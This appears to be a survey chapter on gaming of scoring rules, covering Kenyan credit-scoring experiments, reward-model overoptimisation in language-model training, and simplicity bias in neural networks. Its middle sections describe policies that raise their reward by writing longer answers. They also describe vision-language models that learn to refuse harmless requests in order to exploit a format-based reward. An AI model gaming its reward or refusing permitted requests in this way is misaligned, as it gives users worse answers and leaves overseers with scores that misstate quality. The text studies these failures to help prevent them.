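The cost model was also better at identifying bad rules than at predicting how large their errors would be. With the final cost estimates, it predicted an error of $7.81 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the aware rule, it predicted $4.03, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, and that designers may not need precise cost estimates.

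A survey partly supports this. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The correlation between their answers and the costs measured in the experiment was only 0.30. In simulations where the rule was disclosed, an income rule based on the survey still had a predicted error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for LASSO and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. The survey did not improve predictions of intelligence.

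The field test in Nairobi covered only linear rules. The 2023 version of the paper extends the method to decision trees, but only in theory.

### Why a penalty on features does not help

LASSO's penalty is λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights). It pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight gets, so it removes weak features. A penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight approaches zero, so it rarely removes a feature. LASSO therefore produces short rules that are easy to explain and usually overfit less. But its penalty does not depend on how hard a feature is to fake.

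Björkegren and colleagues show the consequence in a simulation with two behaviours. The right decision is 1.4 times the first plus 1.0 times the second, plus some noise. The first behaviour costs 4 to change and the second costs 32, so the better predictor is much easier to fake. Because the behaviours are unrelated and vary equally, LASSO lowers both weights by the same amount, λ/2. At λ = 2, it drops the second behaviour, which is harder to fake, and leaves the first with a weight of 0.4. The method that accounts for gaming moves weight toward the second behaviour as gaming gets easier.

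A penalty reduces gaming somewhat, because people respond less to smaller weights. A stronger penalty had a similar modest effect on Lowd and Meek's spam filter. When Björkegren and colleagues made both simulated behaviours equally hard to fake, their aware method shrank the weights much as a penalty on squared weights does. But when one behaviour is easier to fake than the other, the penalty still gives more weight to whichever feature predicts best in the training data.

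Designers could also leave out the features that are easy to fake. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, LASSO restricted to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake had a predicted error of $3.60 for income under disclosure, only a cent worse than the aware rule and 27 cents better than unrestricted LASSO. For intelligence, the restriction made no real difference, because it also removed useful information. Judging by these two cases, a designer with a rough idea of which behaviours are easy to fake can get most of the benefit of the aware rule, at least when the prediction is weak anyway.

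### Why retraining can go in circles

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when predictions get worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this retraining with three behaviours. The right decision depends almost entirely on the first behaviour, which has a weight of 3, while the other two each have a weight of 0.1. For half of the people, the difficulty of changing the behaviours is 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and for the other half it is a tenth as much. In each round, the designer fits an ordinary linear rule to the previous round's data, and people then respond to the new rule.

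| Round | Weight on first | Weight on second | Weight on third | Squared loss in training | Squared loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| 1,001 | 3.54 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002 | 0.30 | 2.60 | −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
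| Aware rule | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule is almost perfect on its training data. Once people know it, those with high costs raise the first behaviour by about 3 and those with low costs raise it by about 30. The rule gives this behaviour a weight of 3.01, so the scores are about 9 too high for the high-cost half and about 91 too high for the low-cost half. The mean squared error is then about 4,150, and the simulation's random sample gave 4,198. Subtracting a constant from every score can't fix this, because the errors in the two halves are so different.

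In the second round, the designer trains on data in which the first behaviour mostly reflects who is good at gaming, so its weight drops to nearly zero. The second and third behaviours correlate with the natural level of the first and together can substitute for it. The new rule gives them large weights, one positive and one negative, and people start faking those instead. Since nobody now gains by faking the first behaviour, it returns to its natural level and looks like an excellent predictor again, so the third rule is nearly identical to the first. The rules never settle, even after a thousand rounds, though the training loss looks good every time. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter alternated similarly when both sides kept adapting.

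The aware rule does much worse in training, with a loss of 7.27, but its loss in use is 6.86. That is only a modest improvement on giving everyone the same score, which would have a loss of about 10, calculated from the simulation's settings. Most of the information in the first behaviour is therefore lost once people can fake it.

Retraining works better if the designer keeps the old data. When Björkegren and colleagues trained each new rule on the data from all earlier rounds, the loss fell from 4,198 to 1,491 and then to 10.1, and eventually settled at 7.19, close to the aware rule's loss. But the designer has to go through two disastrous rounds first. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, whose mistakes do little harm and which can be retrained within days. A lender, though, may not learn that its scores were wrong until borrowers have failed to repay.

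The circles are also less dramatic with realistic numbers. In simulations based on the costs measured in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues found that the retrained rule came close to the aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than the original.

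## Small reward models gamed by the language models they train

Unlike the participants in Nairobi, who had to understand a formula before they could game it, a language model can come to game a scoring rule without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The scoring rule is usually a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Developers use reward models because no formula measures helpfulness and people cannot judge every answer a model produces during training.

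### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. The reward model starts as an ordinary language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, the reward r. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

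Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards and doesn't limit how high a reward can go.

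In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 82,000 pairs of answers for a family of Nvidia language models. Some pairs matched a good answer from a weaker language model with an off-topic answer from a stronger one. Wang and colleagues considered it crucial to get bad answers from the stronger model, because they would otherwise have been too easy to tell from the good ones.

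Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable.

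Either method can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stops improving and then falls. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does poorly on new examples. An overoptimised policy gets high rewards on new prompts too, but the reward no longer measures what people want.

### Distance from the starting model

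Researchers describe how far optimisation has gone by how much the policy's answers have changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers y from the new policy, of

log [P(y | new policy) / P(y | starting model)]

The KL divergence is zero if the new policy is the same as the starting model. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9.

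Best-of-n sampling has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Picking the best of n makes that answer nuⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The average of log u for the winning answer is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a KL divergence of 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so researchers often use its square root, d.

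### A large model in place of people

Developers knew about overoptimisation before anyone had measured it systematically. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they optimised a policy against one of these models, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

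Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, scaled so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They excluded two even smaller proxies from the analysis because these barely did better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

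One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers from a policy with 1.2 billion. It chose "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It chose an answer about a tornado from a hundred, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But it chose an answer about a pothole from 30,000, and that had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single prompts are noisy, as Gao and colleagues point out, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model makes mistakes. The experiment measures how far a small model's scores drift from a larger model's, which doesn't include any gap between the larger model's scores and real people's judgments.

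### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the average gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gold score is back at zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's.

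For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

In the illustrative numbers below, α is 0.6 for both methods and β falls slightly, as it does with a larger reward model.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
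|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.12 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 4.1 | 16 | 1.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |

In the best-of-n example, a developer using the better reward model can choose among about 22,000 answers before quality declines, versus about 1,400 with the worse one. The best achievable score, however, rises by only 20%. In reinforcement learning, a similar reduction in β raises the best achievable score by almost half, because that score depends exponentially on α/β.

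Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either predicted less accurately at large distances or needed an extra coefficient.

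Random error in the reward model can't explain the peak on its own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score is then

proxy score × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, every extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement, however far optimisation goes. Real quality declines only if the link between proxy and quality weakens or reverses for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, having seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in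 that data.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement learning results with the same α for every proxy size. Only β changed, falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. By this fit, a larger reward model delays the downturn but does not make the early gains faster.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

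Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the improvement over the starting model is at most

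σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. This argument assumes independence, which is a strong assumption because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. But when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

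More data therefore helps only a little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, this means that one can choose among about twice as many answers when the number of comparisons doubles.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy reward model, and found that the larger policy exploited the proxy's mistakes about as much as the smaller one. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which more capable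 agents often exploited faulty rewards more.

Many developers try to prevent overoptimisation by charging the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

r(y) − λ × log [P(y | policy) / P(y | starting model)]

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it began. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. Its proxy score at that distance was higher, so the reward looked better without any improvement in the answers. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert's textbook says instead that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance.

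KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

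### Larger reward models and longer answers

Wang and colleagues provide more recent evidence from models large enough to be useful. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

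They judged the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another language model compares answers. An option called style control separates an answer's substance from its style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model lost considerably more of its score under style control than those trained with larger ones. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best under style control, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by at most 1%.

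Training with the smallest reward model also required more measures to keep it stable. Without them, runs collapsed early. Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty, changed how they averaged the loss over long answers, and compressed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 so that extreme scores had less influence. With all three changes, training stayed stable for 950 steps, up from 350.

Stable training didn't entirely remove the preference for style. Adding the limit on rewards to the other two changes raised the plain Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-controlled score from 46.6 to 45.8. The difference is small and could be chance, but one would expect it if some of the additional training had gone into style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable and the results were similar without any of these measures, and the final training recipe used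 no KL penalty.

Preferences for length also appear without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, so a single network serves as both policy and reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models trained this way rely more on simple features such as length when they go beyond their training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because length was only one of the features the policy could exploit.

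### Whether size is the cause

Larger reward models may be harder to game because they are usually more accurate, and size is only one way to improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever mix of parameters and data produced it. They compared the held-out loss of many reward models with the gold score after best-of-1,000 sampling, and considered the results weak evidence for the hypothesis.

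The results from Nemotron-Cascade do not separate the effect of a reward model's size from the effect of its accuracy, because the two changed together. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter model got 92.0% of comparisons right and the 72-billion-parameter one 95.2%, so the larger model made about 40% fewer mistakes. But a reward model built on a different 14-billion-parameter language model, which its developers had trained mainly for reasoning, scored 91.7%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model.

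Wang and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score did not always produce the best policy, so ordinary accuracy isn't a complete explanation either. They suspect that once scores are above 90%, specific weaknesses that a policy can exploit matter more than further gains in accuracy. This is plausible because held-out comparisons use ordinary answers, whereas optimisation searches for unusual ones. Two reward models could make the same number of mistakes on ordinary answers, but if one model's mistakes all favour longer answers, a policy can exploit them by writing more.

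The evidence suggests that whether a reward model gets gamed depends less directly on its size than on the function it has learned, particularly whether it gives high scores to something easy to produce. More parameters make a better function possible, and in these experiments they usually led to one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists limited capacity as only one reason why rewards lose information about what people want, alongside checks that record only success or failure and limits on how much text a model can read.

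### When the reward itself is badly designed

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of scale and reward design. They varied the size of the model being trained and used automatic rules as rewards, so the study tests a different kind of scaling from the reward-model experiments. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on images paired with questions, to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A model with 235 billion parameters judged whether each answer had exploited the reward.

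One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so models learned to refuse harmless requests too. The share of answers that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for the smallest model to 18.3% for the largest. But the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than the answers that model gave before reinforcement learning.

A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The 4-billion-parameter model exploited this reward in 16.6% of its answers, less often than the 32-billion-parameter model exploited the first reward. The largest model exploited the second reward in 11.9% of its answers, and 26.4% of its answers were worse than before. A better rule therefore helped about as much as using eight times the parameters, and combining the two worked best.

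Making the rule more elaborate helped only when the added feature was harder to fake. Yao and colleagues added points for mentioning evidence in the image, and the program again checked for keywords. The smallest model's exploitation rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous requests. A model could collect the extra points by naming objects whether or not they supported its answer, much as spammers add good words to an email. In a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the evidence by meaning, and exploitation fell.

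### Retraining the reward model

If a policy moves into territory where the reward model is unreliable, developers can collect new comparisons there and retrain. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and α and β stay the same. The gains add up to

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

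Retraining therefore adds a total of βd × log k over k rounds. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. This calculation assumes that the distances of successive rounds add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people and provided the gold score. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when each round started again from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

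Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Björkegren and colleagues' simulated lender also did best when it kept its old data. Reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, even though they had no more data than it did, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. New comparisons help because they cover the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

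Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards earlier progress. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from its early overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, which the best procedure does not do, so the diminishing gains agree with the formula only in a general way.

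Reward models with 160 million parameters did better throughout than those with 70 million. Size made the most difference when Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from all rounds, using either their average score or their lowest. Both methods came close to the results from pooling all the data when the models were larger, but averaging the smaller models was no better than using the latest one alone. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends such combinations partly because developers cannot always use a larger reward model, which usually requires a larger language model that someone has already trained at great expense.

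## Neural networks that rely on the simplest feature available

A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores has learned a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Large networks often learn shortcuts because they are biased toward simple functions (simplicity bias), and extra capacity does not prevent this. Training only lowers the loss, so if a simple feature already does that, there is little pressure to use anything else.

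### Digits and photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* describes an extreme case, in which networks classified images by reading digits. Each training image had a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Four well-known image networks trained on 50,000 of these images classified new ones almost perfectly.

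To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They scored the results on a scale where 1.0 means the network separates the classes perfectly and about 0.5 means it is guessing. All four networks still scored 1.00 when the photographs were replaced, but scored between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were replaced. Replacing the photographs did not change the networks' confidence either, so nobody could detect a mismatched image, such as a zero above a truck, by looking for unsure answers.

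The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy using them alone.

The researchers also built artificial data and measured each feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, while a five-slab feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands, needs four. They kept the number of bands small because gradient-based training can fail on rules that alternate many times. A network with 2,000 hidden units, given one linear feature and 249 slab features, used only the linear one. Without the linear feature, networks learned the slab features perfectly from the same number of examples.

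The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In one test, the linear feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any one of 49 seven-slab features allowed 100%. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, each network reached only about 95%, all of it from the linear feature. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when no adversary is present.

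Other optimisers and stronger regularisation made no difference on the artificial data. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks, called an ensemble, also made no difference when one noisy feature was simpler than the rest. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks were all 75% accurate, the same as a single network, because their members made the same mistakes. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten was about 20% more accurate than one network.

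The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it err. On the digit-and-photograph images, accuracy under small attacks rose from about zero to at least 98%. They report that the networks still did not use the photographs, but their printed figures for this check contradict the text, possibly because of a labelling mistake. In a test on artificial data, which is better evidence, adversarially trained networks combined several simple features and did not use the complex ones.

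### Why the simple feature wins

One proposed cause is that simple features receive larger gradients early in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* proves this for a small case in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the first input, x₁, equals y. The second input, x₂, is 0 when y is −1, and is +1 or −1 at random when y is +1. Either input determines the label, but separating the two labels using x₂ takes two thresholds instead of one.

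At the start of training, each example that activates a hidden unit changes the unit's weight on each input in proportion to y times that input. This product is always 1 for x₁, so the changes add up. For x₂, it is +1 or −1 equally often when y is +1, and 0 otherwise, so the changes cancel. After a few steps, the network classifies almost perfectly using x₁, and its weights on x₂ have barely changed from their random starting values.

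The pushes on x₂ would eventually stop cancelling, because a unit with some weight on x₂ responds more to one side than to the other, but by then little error is left to correct. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, points out that examples a network has already learned produce very small gradients. With the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When p rises from 50% to 99%, the gradient falls to a fiftieth of its size.

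What a network learns first affects which features it relies on later, as expected if this account is right. Networks that had learned slab features before the researchers added a linear one began using the linear feature too, but kept some of their reliance on the slabs.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed, as another cause, that simple functions fill more of the parameter space, so a search that starts at random is more likely to find one. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 16 give the same answer for every input, and each of the other 11 produces a different rule. A random setting therefore gives a constant answer more than half the time, and "yes only if both inputs are 1" one time in 27.

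The two causes are compatible. The gradient argument, unlike the counting argument, depends on how training moves through the parameters. The effect of earlier learning suggests that this path matters at least somewhat.

### One feature to attack

The researchers searched for a single small change that would fool one of the digit-reading networks on many images. The search could alter any pixel, but 99.3% of the change was in the digit half.

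An attack developed on one network can also work on another. On the artificial data, three different kinds of network were vulnerable to nearly the same change, because all of them had learned the same simple feature. An attacker could therefore develop the attack on their own model, much as a spammer can find good words using somebody else's filter.

A network that used every feature would be harder to fool. If it averaged the evidence from d equally good features, an attacker would have to alter a large share of them, and the total size of the change would grow with the square root of d. With fifty features, it would be roughly seven times as large as with one.

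These experiments were designed to make the bias visible. In real data, the features are rarely all perfect predictors, and when a complex feature predicts better than a simple one, the amount of data affects which one a network learns.

### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. You can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

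bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the rule assigns to that label. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time and assigns each of its answers a probability of 80%. Each label it predicts correctly then takes 0.32 bits and each one it gets wrong takes 2.32, for an average of 0.72 bits per label.

Marty and colleagues use the example of sorting pictures of birds into water birds and land birds. The numbers here are invented. One rule uses the background, takes 100 bits to describe and is right 80% of the time. Another uses the bird's shape, takes 2,000 bits and is right 95% of the time. A third also uses marks left by each camera, which reveal where the picture was taken. It takes 20,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. The table gives the total bits for each rule.

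| Training pictures | Background | Shape | Shape and camera marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **822** | 2,286 | 20,081 |
| 10,000 | 7,319 | **4,864** | 20,808 |
| 100,000 | 72,293 | 30,640 | **28,079** |

A rule with a longer description becomes the best one when it shortens the encoded labels by more bits than it adds to the description. The shape rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the background rule but encodes the labels in 0.44 fewer bits per picture, so its total message becomes shorter at about 4,400 pictures. The camera rule gives the shortest message from about 87,500 pictures.

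This also explains why more data would not have helped the digit-reading networks. Both halves of the image predicted the label perfectly, so however many examples there were, a rule based on the photograph would not have predicted any label better than a rule based on the digit.

In the bird example, more data helps at first and then does harm. A learner with 1,000 pictures relies on the background and fails on a duck standing in a field. With 10,000 it uses the bird's shape, which works anywhere. With 100,000 it has enough data to justify learning the camera marks, and may then fail at a new site with new cameras. Limiting the data can therefore act as regularisation. Collecting pictures from more sites makes the learner abandon the background sooner, because the background then predicts the label less well.

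Marty and colleagues tested the account on small networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour was right 75% of the time. The networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many.

In another version, shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour determined the label exactly, but which label each colour indicated depended on which of two sources the image came from, and only a pattern in the last column of pixels identified the source. To use colour this way, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the memorised patterns as the data increased. Having more patterns to memorise delayed this switch.

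The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. The shift was more gradual than the theory implies, because real networks can use both features at once.

The high correlation is less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measured a rule's description length. They trained the same kind of network on one feature at a time and added up its excess error during training, so a "simple" rule is one that this network learns from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will rely on when both are available. This is a useful result, but weaker than showing that networks favor the rule with the shortest description.

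How simple a feature is depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network may need fewer examples to adopt a complex rule because it already contains part of that rule. Simplicity also depends on the model's design. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared two versions of a forecasting model. The version that read 16 consecutive values as one unit largely missed fast oscillations, but the version that read one value at a time could capture them.

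### Low frequencies in pictures of texture

Shortcuts also reduce accuracy on real images. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine detail matters, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry features such as shading and camera effects.

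They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%, even though the networks had less information. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of an object matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. These gains are for the best amount of removal in each task, which a practitioner would have to find by trial.

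The shortcut hurt accuracy more when conditions changed. Adding light artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the original networks by up to 70%, and removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blurring the images barely affected the original networks because it removes fine detail, which they were not using. Relying on a shortcut therefore makes a network vulnerable to changes in that one feature, while changes to other features have little effect.

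Şirin and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 2.5 to 25.6 million parameters. They report that much larger pretrained models can avoid the shortcut but do not always. They also report that a small network trained without the low frequencies is sometimes considerably more accurate.

### What the network retains about the photograph

Although a network's answers do not depend on the photograph, its internal signals might still contain information about it. Yunis tested this by training a simple four-layer network on the digit-and-photograph images and then fitting a probe, a small classifier that reads the signals in the middle layers. The probe correctly distinguished cars from trucks 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

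This is modest evidence. Yunis thinks the figure is probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the network. The figure comes from five networks combined, and only the first had ordinary training. An untrained network also passes on some information about its input, and Yunis gives no figure for an untrained network as a comparison.

If the network contains the information, engineers might be able to recover it by retraining only the last layer, which would take less computation than starting again. But without retraining, the information doesn't protect the network, because its answer still depends on the digit.

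Yunis's main experiment forced networks to use the photograph. Yunis trained a network, computed the three input patterns to which each layer responded most strongly, then trained a new network that could not use those patterns, and repeated this many times. The strongest patterns in the first network were digit detectors. In early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong and swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In late rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 60% of the answers wrong. The probe's accuracy also rose, to 69%, but the increase is about as large as the variation between runs.

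The method did not carry over to larger image networks. On a new task, ensembles trained this way scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for ordinary ensembles. Yunis suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

### The same bias limits overfitting

Simplicity bias also helps to explain why large networks often do well on new data, even though they have far more freedom than the ninth-degree polynomial that overfitted ten points. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* reviews the work of many researchers who think these networks do well because training favours simple functions among all those that fit the data, as if it included a penalty on complexity.

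Yunis provides some evidence that neural networks learn a simpler function when the data contain a simple rule. A simple network, with the same capacity each time, perfectly fitted both true labels and random ones. Its inner layers responded strongly to only a few patterns when it learned the true labels, and to many more when it learned the random ones.

As Yunis suppressed the bias by blocking more of the digit patterns, the networks still fit their training images almost perfectly but made more mistakes on new ones. The photographs were harder to learn from than the digits, and the digits were a reliable guide in these data as long as nobody changed them.

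## Image classifiers that need more capacity to resist small perturbations

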